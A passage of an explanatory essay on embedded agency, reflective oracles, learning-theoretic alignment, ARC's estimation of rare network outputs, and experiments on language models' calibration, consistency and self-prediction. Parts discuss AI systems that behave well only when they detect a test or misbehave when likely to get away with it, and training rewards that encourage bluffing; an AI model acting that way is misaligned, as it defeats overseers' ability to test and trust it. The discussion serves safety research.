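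Reflective oracles solve an old problem about players who learn to predict one another. Bayesian players learn to predict each other accurately if each starts by giving some probability to what the others actually do. This is hard to arrange because a player's best response to the strategies it considers possible may not be among the strategies the others consider possible. If the others start considering it, their own best responses may change, and the same problem recurs.

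*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that avoids this. The set includes every computable strategy, as well as best responses to beliefs about the set itself. If the players know the game and repeat it forever, they eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing only their own strategy. If they don't know the game, the result still holds for players who repeatedly pick one of their hypotheses at random and act for a while as if it were true. The same method produces an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

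These strategies are limit-computable, so a program can produce guesses that get closer to the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Logical induction has the same drawback. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that agents with reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, and so know all the consequences of their beliefs. They can therefore predict themselves, but their example doesn't show how an agent with limited time should do it.

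### Universes that contain the agent

AIXI predicts its observations but treats its own actions as coming from outside the world. The most direct way to change this is to use Solomonoff induction to predict both actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictor can fail in a simple world, where every action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the predictor gives to the correct series of rewards shrinks to 0. For ordinary AIXI, that probability never falls below a fixed positive number. However, the proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, in a pattern no program could generate. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose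 such actions itself.

A small correction fixes this example. Solomonoff induction reserves some probability for programs that stop producing output, so it might give 60% to a reward of 1 and 20% to a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter show that if these numbers are rescaled to add up to 100%, here 75% and 25%, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, even against an adversary. They doubt that this also works for environments that involve chance. They prefer a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, though they consider its unlimited computing power a serious limitation and don't know how it would approach improving itself.

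The agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which a team at Google published in November 2025, treats its whole universe as an unknown program, so its own actions count as evidence about similar agents. For example, the agent might have these beliefs about a prisoner's dilemma with a similar program:

| | Other program cooperates | Other program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 40% | 10% |
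| Agent defects | 10% | 40% |

With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating gives the agent an 80% chance of getting 2, for an expected payoff of 1.6. Defecting gives it a 20% chance of 3 and an 80% chance of 1, for an expected payoff of 1.4, so it cooperates. The team proves that a prior that favours short programs always creates some link between the agent's behaviour and the rest of its universe, because two agents take less space to describe if they share code. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the link is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

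The main result is that the agent's predictions, including those about itself, almost surely converge to the truth. This requires the agent to give nonzero probability to the universe it lives in, which is difficult because that universe contains the agent and all its beliefs. Reflective oracles meet this requirement, as does a new kind of oracle that answers questions only about the agent's own predictor. To choose the best action, the agent must also give each of its possible actions a probability above 0.

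That last condition prevents the 0/0 in the five-and-ten problem, but the agent can still take the wrong bill. Suppose that whenever it faces the choice, it has these beliefs:

- 98% that it takes the $5 and gets $5
- 1.9% that it takes the $10 and gets nothing
- 0.1% that it takes the $10 and gets $10

It therefore expects taking the $10 to yield an average of 0.1/2 × $10, or 50 cents. It takes the $5, as it expected to, and gets $5. Its predictions about what actually happens are very good, but it never finds out that it is wrong about the $10. The team proves that for any deterministic way of behaving, there are beliefs that would keep an agent behaving that way. Random exploration could get the agent to behave differently, but the team warns that it might also permanently disable the agent.

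The team avoids logical counterfactuals this way, but a bad prior can do the same damage as a spurious proof. The agents are also uncomputable and must all consult the same oracle, which in effect supplies them with predictions that are already consistent. The team expects practical approximations to violate the requirement that the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, and doesn't know how much of the benefit would remain.

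### Limits on accurate and trusted systems

Self-reference also limits systems that only answer questions. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if some group of people assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

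Suppose a system A judges whether programs stop, and always gives an answer. Someone writes a program G that asks A about G itself. If A answers that G stops, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops immediately. If A is accurate, it can't answer that G stops, because that answer would be wrong. It must therefore answer something else, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this short proof, but A can never give the correct answer.

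People have an advantage here only because they assume A is accurate. If A assumed this about itself, it would conclude that G stops and give that answer, and G would run forever. A second AI that trusted A could solve the problem as easily as a person. One could also set the same trap for a person by writing a program that asks that person what the program will do. The theorem is therefore better evidence that a reasoner can't fully trust itself than that humans have an ability machines lack. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior in general.

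One variation on the proof concerns questions that a long enough calculation would settle. For any number of steps T, there is a program that people who trust A can prove in a few lines doesn't stop within T steps, but A itself would need almost T steps to answer. Another variation covers whether a program ever enters a harmful state, which a safety check might test.

Allowing the system to give uncertain answers doesn't remove the limit. Suppose it may answer "stops" with any probability within 25 percentage points of the program's real chance of stopping. There is still a program that stops at least 99% of the time, but the system must always answer "don't know" about it. The 25-point requirement applies to every program separately, so it is much stricter than ordinary calibration.

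Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system with these limits could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The examples in their proofs are programs written to defeat the system, and it is not dangerous for a safety checker to output "don't know" for such a program. The limit would matter more if AI systems regularly had to check programs that call those same systems, which Panigrahy and Sharan think is plausible.

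### Agents that nobody builds

An obvious objection to the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge is that nobody builds AI systems that choose actions by searching for proofs about their own code. *Troll Bridge* doesn't claim that such cases are common. The only catastrophic example it suggests is an alien superintelligence that trolls a human-made AI, and it doesn't treat this as a leading concern.

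Demski and Garrabrant also say that they study the five-and-ten problem because it exposes a confusion about how any agent works out what its options would lead to, not because they predict that intelligent machines will get into trouble by inferring their own actions. The confusion arises even when the agent knows everything about its situation and only has to pick the larger sum. They compare themselves to a computer scientist who tries to understand faster programs by studying one that is too slow to run. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it gives developers no particular reason to expect a trained system to take the $5.

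Self-reference also causes trouble for predictors that don't use proofs. If a program can run a predictor on itself, it can do the opposite of what the predictor predicts. This works whether the predictor is a theorem prover or a neural network. A predictor that gives probabilities can limit its error by answering 50%, much as a reflective oracle does, but that doesn't help anyone who needs to know what the program will do.

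How much this matters in practice depends on how often an AI's predictions influence what it predicts. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but an AI that negotiates with copies of itself, or whose overseers respond to its forecasts, has to predict outcomes that partly depend on its predictions. Even then, most of the people and programs it deals with won't act to make its predictions false.

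*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* compares its agents to current AI models, which also learn to predict sequences that contain both their own actions and what they observe. But these models learn from large batches of separate examples and don't update exactly by Bayes' theorem. The team says that training a network to reliably approximate their ideal predictor is an open problem. Developers therefore can't use the theorems to work out how well a trained model will predict its own behaviour, though they can measure this in experiments. The agent that keeps taking the $5 because of a bad prior may be a more realistic warning, since a trained system could also wrongly expect a good option to turn out badly and so never try it.

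## Theories that do without formal logic, from 2019

Spurious proofs and Troll Bridge are problems for agents that believe formal proofs. Some researchers accept that safe AI needs a theory of what a bounded reasoner should believe, but think the theory can be about programs, rewards and probabilities instead of logical sentences. In 2019, Demski debated this with Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who applies learning theory to alignment. Learning theory studies how much experience a learner needs to perform well.

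### Practice before the first try

An agent's goal is reward, but it can learn a lot by predicting what it will see, even while it does nothing and gets no reward. Demski argued that computations can be useful practice in the same way. An agent that has just learned the rules of chess can play through imaginary games to find out which strategies work before it plays a real game. It could also test ways of reasoning on programs it has time to run, then apply the successful ones to programs that are too slow to run.

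Kosoy wanted to start from a measure of success. Learning theorists often use regret, the reward an agent misses because it didn't know the relevant facts about its environment from the start. If the best option pays $10 a day and an agent earns $940 in 100 days while learning which option is best, its regret is $60. A regret bound limits how fast regret can grow. Kosoy could explain how better predictions reduce regret, but knew of no similar explanation of how proving theorems would reduce it. Kosoy also doubted that formal reasoning about programs too slow to run would lead to anything practical that simpler methods couldn't provide.

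Demski replied that the agent only needs to learn from fast programs how to judge slow ones, not prove theorems about them. Kosoy thought this idea had merit but didn't think studying it required formal logic. They still disagreed about what a theory is for. Demski wanted to explain things people seem to do well, such as judging how likely an unproved conjecture is to be true, and valued logical induction for this even though it is far too slow to use. Kosoy preferred to define what an intelligent agent achieves, since we can only speculate about how one works inside.

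They also differed over offers like the one about the digit of π. If an agent treats each offer as one of a long series, it can learn from its record that paying is profitable on average. Demski objected that this leaves the hard part, choosing the series, to the trainers. He thought the agent should work out for itself which other calculations resemble its situation. Kosoy asked how an agent could learn even the rules of chess without a sequence of experiences. Demski agreed that it needs experience to learn the rules, but wanted it to be able to learn to play well just by thinking.

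Kosoy also suggested a way for programs that can read each other's code to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Each program can change its answer while it runs, and the game stops at a random moment. A program could start with "cooperate", simulate its opponent, and copy the opponent's current answer. Suppose the game has a 10% chance of stopping at each step and copying takes one step. With the payoffs used earlier, an opponent that always defects gets 3 if the game stops at once and 1 if it stops later, for an average of 1.2, compared with 2 for cooperating. Critch's programs use Löb's theorem to achieve the same cooperation, whereas these only need to run each other.

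### An agent with a computer attached

Kosoy's version of learning from computations is called Turing reinforcement learning. The agent learns from rewards and can have a computer run any program for a limited time. The agent assumes from the start that the computer's answers are consistent. Its hypotheses can refer to programs, for example "this machine breaks down on the days when program P outputs 1". The agent chooses which programs to run and when, just as it chooses its other actions.

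Kosoy considers a short, slow program P and a long, fast program Q that always give the same output. For example, P might be 20 bits long and take an hour to run, while Q is 1,000 bits long and takes a second. An agent that gets one bit of evidence from observing a machine each day would need about 20 days to learn that the machine follows P. But if the agent has only one minute to react each day, P is too slow to help. Learning directly that the machine follows Q would take about 1,000 days.

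The agent can instead compare P with Q on its computer whenever it has nothing else to do. A thousand comparisons at an hour each take about six weeks. Once it is confident that the two programs agree, it can combine this with what it learned in the first 20 days and use Q to predict the machine. The six weeks of computing replace 980 days of observation, and the agent doesn't have to prove anything.

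However, agreement on a thousand inputs doesn't guarantee agreement on the next one, as the example of n² + n + 41 showed. The agent also has to find Q among the 2^1000 strings of that length. Kosoy counted how much experience the agent needs, but not how much computation the search takes. Kosoy called the proposal "rather half-baked" and had not yet proved a regret bound for it.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

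An embedded agent can't describe its whole world, so Kosoy gives it incomplete hypotheses, which describe only part of that world. For example, an agent might believe that every even-numbered signal from a device is a 1 and have no view about the odd-numbered signals, which a cleverer agent may control. A Bayesian would have to assign probabilities to the odd-numbered signals too.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, represents an incomplete hypothesis as the set of all probability distributions that fit it. The agent judges each action by the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set gives it. If someone offers the agent an even $1 bet on each of 100 signals, it bets on the 50 even-numbered ones, wins $50, and declines the rest because it might lose them all. This caution can make the agent earn less. It would prefer an action worth between $4 and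 $6 to one worth between $0 and $20, even if the second usually turned out to be worth $15.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) examines how much computation this kind of learning takes. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the robust version, the true hypothesis gives each option a set of possible distributions, and an opponent picks one from the set in every round. Suppose option A's average reward is always at least 4 and option B's is always at least 2. A learner that knew this could guarantee an average of 4 a round by choosing A, so the learner's regret is measured against 4, even if the opponent sometimes lets B yield 10.

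They found an efficient learner for a special case in which the rewards and the hypotheses follow linear equations. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so with 100 times as many rounds, the average regret per round falls to about a tenth. No learner can do much better. But several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for any of them would prove that P equals NP.

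Leaving out logic therefore doesn't remove the computational problem. The special case doesn't even involve running programs or judging successors, and Kosoy and Pathak present it as a small step. NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances, so some method may still do well on the ones an AI usually faces. But that method might lack the guarantee that makes Kosoy's approach attractive for safety.

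### Uncertainty about the AI itself

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, studies how people should reason about an AI rather than how the AI should reason. Even with all of a trained network's weights, overseers can't work out what it will do with every input.

Suppose a network does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including such an input, so the testers will almost certainly see no failures. If people use the network a billion times a day, they should expect about one catastrophe a day. Nor can anyone prove that the network never fails, because that claim is false.

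Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give an example where a third method works. SHA-256 is a standard security function that turns any input into a 256-bit code. If a model outputs the SHA-256 code of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces one particular dangerous code. But the function scrambles its input so thoroughly that one can treat each bit of the code as a fair coin toss and estimate the probability of the dangerous code at 1 in 2^256.

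In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study heuristic arguments like this one, which treat two quantities as unrelated until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. Twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, show how the estimates change as such reasons are added. If the earlier chance of about 1 in 230 applied independently to N and N + 2 near 10^100, both would be prime about once in 53,000 tries. But if N is prime it must be odd, so N + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about 1 in 26,500. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate to about 1 in 35,300, and accounting for all larger primes lowers it to about 1 in 40,000.

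New arguments can overturn an estimate like this, but not a correct proof. Christiano and his co-authors wanted a heuristic estimator, a procedure that takes a quantity and a list of arguments and returns a best guess. Their main open problem is to find one that accepts sensible uses of the presumption of independence and rejects spurious ones. Otherwise, someone might push an estimate up or down by choosing which arguments to supply, much as Demski's troll does with theorems. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores the further requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors, which resembles a logical inductor's trust in its later probabilities.

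### Experiments on rare outputs

Wu and Hilton tested several methods of estimating how often a small language model would choose a particular token, a word or part of a word, as its next output. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or pieces of Python code. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured the true values by running each model on 2^32 inputs, or about 4.3 billion. They limited each method to the equivalent of 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would rarely produce the token.

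One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for the bias that the search introduces. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common as it would be by chance, each success with that input counts as a thousandth of a success. The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the numbers that the network computes just before its output. Its best version splits each set of numbers into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that the parts are independent. It can then combine any first part with any second part, so 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion artificial cases.

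Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than the other. Wu and Hilton were still interested in the other approach because importance sampling fails if the search can't find a bad input, as with SHA-256. Importance sampling also adds little to training, since lowering its estimate amounts to training the model on the bad inputs the search found, which developers already do.

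Parulekar and Liu (2026) re-examined these methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often gave the rarest tokens a probability of zero. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate their probabilities, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let y be x². The two are uncorrelated, but y is never 1 when x is 0. Presuming independence gives that impossible combination a probability of 1/3 × 2/3, or about 22%.

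Their own method approaches a rare event in stages. If one case in ten gets through each of nine stages, the final event has a probability of one in a billion, but no stage is too rare to sample. When the score treated overestimates and underestimates alike, this method did better than activation extrapolation on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who fears a missed catastrophe more than a false alarm might reasonably prefer activation extrapolation. The new method relies on an assumed distribution for the network's internal numbers, and badly underestimated some probabilities where that assumption failed.

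The outputs in all these experiments are much simpler than the ones that worry people. A harmful plan takes many steps, and a single dangerous token would be easy to block. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model to define more complicated events, for instance by counting code as faulty if GPT-4 labels it as buggy. They also hope to catch a system that behaves well only when it detects a test. To do this, they would estimate how often the system does something catastrophic over a range of inputs so wide that everything it could meet after release has some tiny chance of appearing.

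The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also includes estimating the probability of rare outputs in *Probabilistic Methods*, its list of topics for alignment researchers, because an AI might misbehave only when it is likely to get away with it. Another topic on the list is developing frameworks for reasoning without logical omniscience.

### Predicting a network without running it

In November 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set the more specific goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling does. The post introduced the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that a "mechanistic" method can estimate anything sampling can, at least as well and with the same amount of compute.

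The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the researcher Michael Winer explains it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. His example is estimating the share of numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. If 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 60%. Winer's mechanistic estimator starts at 50% and treats each number as no evidence about the others, so its estimate rises only to 50.00001%.

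That looks perverse if the true share is 60%, but Winer thinks there would then be some reason for the excess, which one could give to the estimator as advice. The same caution makes sense for a network that may have learned to recognise tests. ARC is willing to use ordinary sampling to learn what questions people ask, because the public hasn't been trained to mislead developers.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied the idea to simple networks with random weights. For example, some neurons pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into 0. If such a neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives its average output without sampling as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

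A whole network is harder, because its neurons affect one another. The team's algorithm tracks the averages in each layer, how the neurons vary together, and sometimes how their values depart from a bell curve. It uses the weights to calculate these quantities one layer at a time until it reaches the output. On networks 256 neurons wide, its best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

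The method did well on rare events. With about as much computing as 5,695 sample runs, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, whereas sampling would usually have returned zero. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reported methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems. One of these problems is counting the settings of a list of true-or-false variables that satisfy a set of random conditions. If each condition rules out an eighth of the settings, a first guess is that (7/8)^10, or about 26%, of the settings satisfy ten conditions.

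Random networks have learned no strategies that the presumption of independence could miss. Trained networks are the real test, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made much less progress with them. The leading AI systems have many billions of parameters, but according to ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), the largest trained network that its researchers more or less fully understood had 32, and they had not managed to understand one with 432.

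Winer's plan is to watch a network during training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and give these records to the estimator as advice. Developers would then train the network to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe. Watching training matters because most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a finished network's weights were that opaque, studying them would be hopeless. But Winer says ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding and using structure, and that continued failure on simple cases would be "a huge red flag".

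### A conjecture that an AI refuted

For about six months in 2026, ARC also worked on a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling after n samples is proportional to 1/n, so the sum of these errors over all n grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep this sum finite, as it would be if the squared error fell like 1/n². Researchers could then have searched for estimators with this exact property instead of relying on the vague word "mechanistic".

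Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues announced on 4 December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026), that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they checked in Lean. The counterexample refutes a version of the conjecture that counts only how often an estimator reads its data, and it means the main version is very likely false. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and ARC became only slightly less confident in its wider programme. The work had taken about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues consider this a strategic mistake, because it was predictable that AI systems would probably soon be able to settle such a formal question.

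Kosoy's work and ARC's would help with alignment in different ways. Kosoy's regret bound would limit how much a particular kind of agent could lose while it learned, even if its hypotheses left out most of the world. Developers would have to build such an agent or show that a trained one satisfies the bound. The approach will have failed if no set of hypotheses rich enough to include programs and other agents can be learned efficiently. ARC's estimates would apply to whatever network developers had trained, however it reasoned. Researchers can test the estimates now by comparing their errors with those of sampling, given the same amount of computing. If the estimates remain less accurate than sampling on small trained networks, even with good advice about structure, the plan won't work on large ones.

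The matching sampling principle is harder to test, because as long as "mechanistic" has no exact definition, a defender can answer any failure by saying that nobody has found the right estimator or advice yet. Both approaches also need somebody to specify the goal. Regret depends on a reward function, and an estimate of catastrophic risk depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

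ARC's experience gives some support to Soares and Fallenstein's claim that people have to understand a problem before they can hand it to a machine. OpenAI's model could refute the stronger conjecture because ARC had stated it exactly. The matching sampling principle has no exact statement yet, so nobody can ask an AI to prove or refute it. Since the counterexample, Hilton and colleagues have put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.

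## What trained systems do, since 2022

The OpenAI model that refuted ARC's conjecture must have had some ability to judge which mathematical ideas were worth pursuing, but nobody has reported giving it a theory for doing so. Christiano and other sceptics would expect training to produce this ability. Experiments since 2022 give some idea of how far it extends.

If the sceptics are right, trained systems should give good probabilities to statements nobody has settled, and consistent probabilities to related statements. They should also be able to predict their own behaviour and to choose sensibly when other programs are predicting them, including on problems unlike those in their training. Errors that persist as systems become more capable would count against the sceptics, especially errors on questions whose answers nobody can check. Skill at mathematics tests only part of the disagreement.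 Bensinger accepted in 2018 that trial and error might produce a capable AI, but doubted that its developers could predict how safe it would be.

### Proofs of famous problems

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. A month later it released 706 significant results at once (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

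To find such proofs, a system has to guess which intermediate claims are probably true and which approaches are likely to work, because it can't try every route. Even a proof of only 100 steps, with ten reasonable options at each, would have 10^100 possible routes. AI systems now guess well enough to settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations, which is the sceptics' best evidence.

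People supplied some of the judgement. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge first tackled an easier setting, then directed the search to another setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude contributed a key suggestion near the end.

Proof checking also hides overconfidence. Suppose each attempt at a theorem has a 1% chance of working. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 99.996%, even if the system was sure every time that it had succeeded. Lean rejects the failures, so a very overconfident system can still prove famous theorems. An AI that has to judge whether a plan is safe before anyone carries it out has no such check, so its confidence matters much more.

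### Stated confidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that Anthropic's larger language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question. This estimate rose when the researchers added a hint for solving a mathematical word problem. A logically omniscient reasoner would learn nothing from such a hint. The models had therefore learned a simple way to update on logical evidence, though their estimates were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task.

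Training with a logarithmic score should produce this sort of calibration, but later training can damage it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the model's calibration on a multiple-choice test was much worse after the training stage that turned it into an assistant than before.

Rewarding correct answers can also encourage bluffing. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Whether training produces honest confidence therefore depends on the reward, and developers have to decide what they want from a system's confidence before they can choose a reward.

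*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) tested models on very hard expert questions, a large share of them in mathematics, and measured how confident the models were in their answers. The leading models of early 2025 got about a tenth of the questions right or fewer, but were usually confident. Their calibration errors were above 70%.

Part of this error arises because the test's makers kept questions that leading models had failed. A calibrated model that is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers will get about 100 of them wrong. On a test of only those 100 questions, it would be 90% confident and never right. Some of the official answers may also have been wrong. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated that about 30% of those in chemistry and biology probably were. Developers have long since replaced the models tested.

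Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at telling them apart, and several models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. The models chose tasks roughly sensibly given their own estimates, so their poor decisions came mainly from overestimating their chances. If success earns $10 and failure costs $10, a model that expects to succeed 70% of the time will accept a task, but it will lose an average of $2 if its real chance is 40%.

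This is better evidence against the sceptics than the exam is, because Barkan and colleagues did not choose tasks on which the models were already known to be overconfident, and because greater general ability did not reliably fix the overconfidence. But some of the models became less overconfident after seeing examples of their own failures, so developers may be able to train away much of the error on tasks where failure is visible.

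### Whether related answers agree

People can catch some errors without knowing the right answer, by asking related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tried this on systems including a chess engine far stronger than any human player. They found equivalent positions that the engine evaluated in opposite ways, which means its evaluations of purely logical facts contradicted each other.

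Such contradictions can be very rare, so a tester may need to search for them deliberately, much as the second learner does in Christiano's consistency game. Fluri and colleagues also found that consistency varied between systems of different designs, and that the more consistent systems did not necessarily perform better on standard measures. A developer therefore can't assume that a system will become more consistent as it becomes more skilled.

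When asked to forecast events, GPT-4 sometimes gave an event and its negation probabilities that did not add up to 100%, or changed its forecast when the question was only reworded. Its predictions for a sports record could rise and then fall over the years, although a record can move in only one direction.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures a contradiction by how much a trader could earn from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader can sell the forecaster a $1 ticket on each party for 60 cents, collecting $1.20. At most one ticket pays, so the trader keeps at least 20 cents. This makes the Dutch book argument a test of trained systems. Forecasters that did well on this test also tended to be more accurate once the results were known, so developers could use it to compare forecasts about events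 that are still years away.

Giving the same answer to different wordings of a question is a less informative kind of coherence. In earlier work that *Consistency Checks* cites, it had little or no correlation with accuracy on a test of common misconceptions. It is also the easiest kind to achieve, since it only requires a system to treat equivalent statements alike. Even so, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of test questions when researchers rephrased them.

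More recent models can be more consistent than people in this narrow sense. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared nine models with human survey participants. When a question was reworded, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time. One model, Scout, did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight always did. On a personality questionnaire, Scout repeated its answers more reliably than people did, but it also agreed more often than they did with pairs of statements that contradict each other. A system can therefore be very consistent about each statement and still be incoherent about how the statements are related. The questions were about attitudes, so the results are weak evidence about mathematics.

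People make similar mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and models everyday problems about cause and effect, then changed one word so that the correct answer changed. Often neither the people nor the models noticed. That makes it unfair to demand perfect coherence from machines. But the errors were very similar from one model to another, which weakens Christiano's suggestion that an AI should act only when several predictors agree. If five models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is little more evidence than one model's answer.

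Occasional slips can also look like incoherence. Suppose a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent. Asked five versions of the same question, it will get all five right only about 86% of the time, even if it has no mistaken belief about how they are related.

Slips like these are a bigger problem for systems that act on their own for long periods. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of getting 100 independent steps right, unless it could notice and correct its errors.

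### Predicting their own answers

A language model can be set to choose its most probable next word every time. Its weights then determine its answer to a given prompt, so a model that predicts its own answer is reasoning about the output of a known program. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested how well models do this by describing a prompt to a model and asking about a property of the answer it would give, such as whether the next number in a sequence would be even. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

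Without special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

They also trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples that Llama had been trained on. Llama still predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed to match, even though it had not been told about the change.

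Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then report the property without giving the answer. That would explain why the models did badly when the answer was long, such as a story. A model can compute one number within a single reply, but it cannot compose a whole story first. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy has the same difficulty when she tries to predict her own behavior by simulating herself to the end. Long outputs matter most to a developer, because an AI that carries out a week of research makes thousands of choices that depend on earlier ones.

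The later paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) examined self-knowledge more directly. Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a particular concept into Claude models while they were running and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. The best models noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Some real self-knowledge therefore arose without anyone designing it, but it was far too unreliable for overseers to depend on.

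These experiments are encouraging for the sceptics, since training improved self-prediction without a reflective oracle. They also point to a problem for oversight, because a more capable model trained on ample evidence of a weaker model's behaviour predicted that behaviour less well than the weaker model itself did. Overseers might ask a system what it would do, but they would have to trust it to answer honestly.

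### Decisions about copies and predictors

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models reason about situations in which someone predicts or copies the agent's decision. Some questions, such as what a particular theory recommends, have answers that all decision theorists accept. Others ask which choice the model favours in cases on which they disagree.

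Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to favour evidential decision theory on the disputed ones. Attitudes differed widely between models, but each model's attitudes were fairly consistent across question types. Training gave these systems recognisable views on a dispute philosophers have not settled, and the developers do not seem to have chosen those views.

An evidential agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself, so this tendency might prevent some of the losses that Soares and Fallenstein feared from causal agents. But evidential agents refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and they can respond badly when they think an action is very unlikely. The questions measured what models said about imaginary cases, and a model that has read many arguments for cooperating with copies may repeat them without acting on them.

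Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies given the same prompt can act differently. Suppose each cooperates with probability c. With the payoffs used earlier, the expected result for each copy is

2c² + 3c(1 − c) + (1 − c)² = 1 + c

so both do best by always cooperating. An agent that takes the other copy's probability as fixed will still find that defecting earns it 1 more. Training does not automatically remove this disagreement. If developers reward a model for its results against an opponent whose behaviour does not change, it learns to defect. If every change to the model also changes its opponent, and the training takes account of this, it learns to cooperate.

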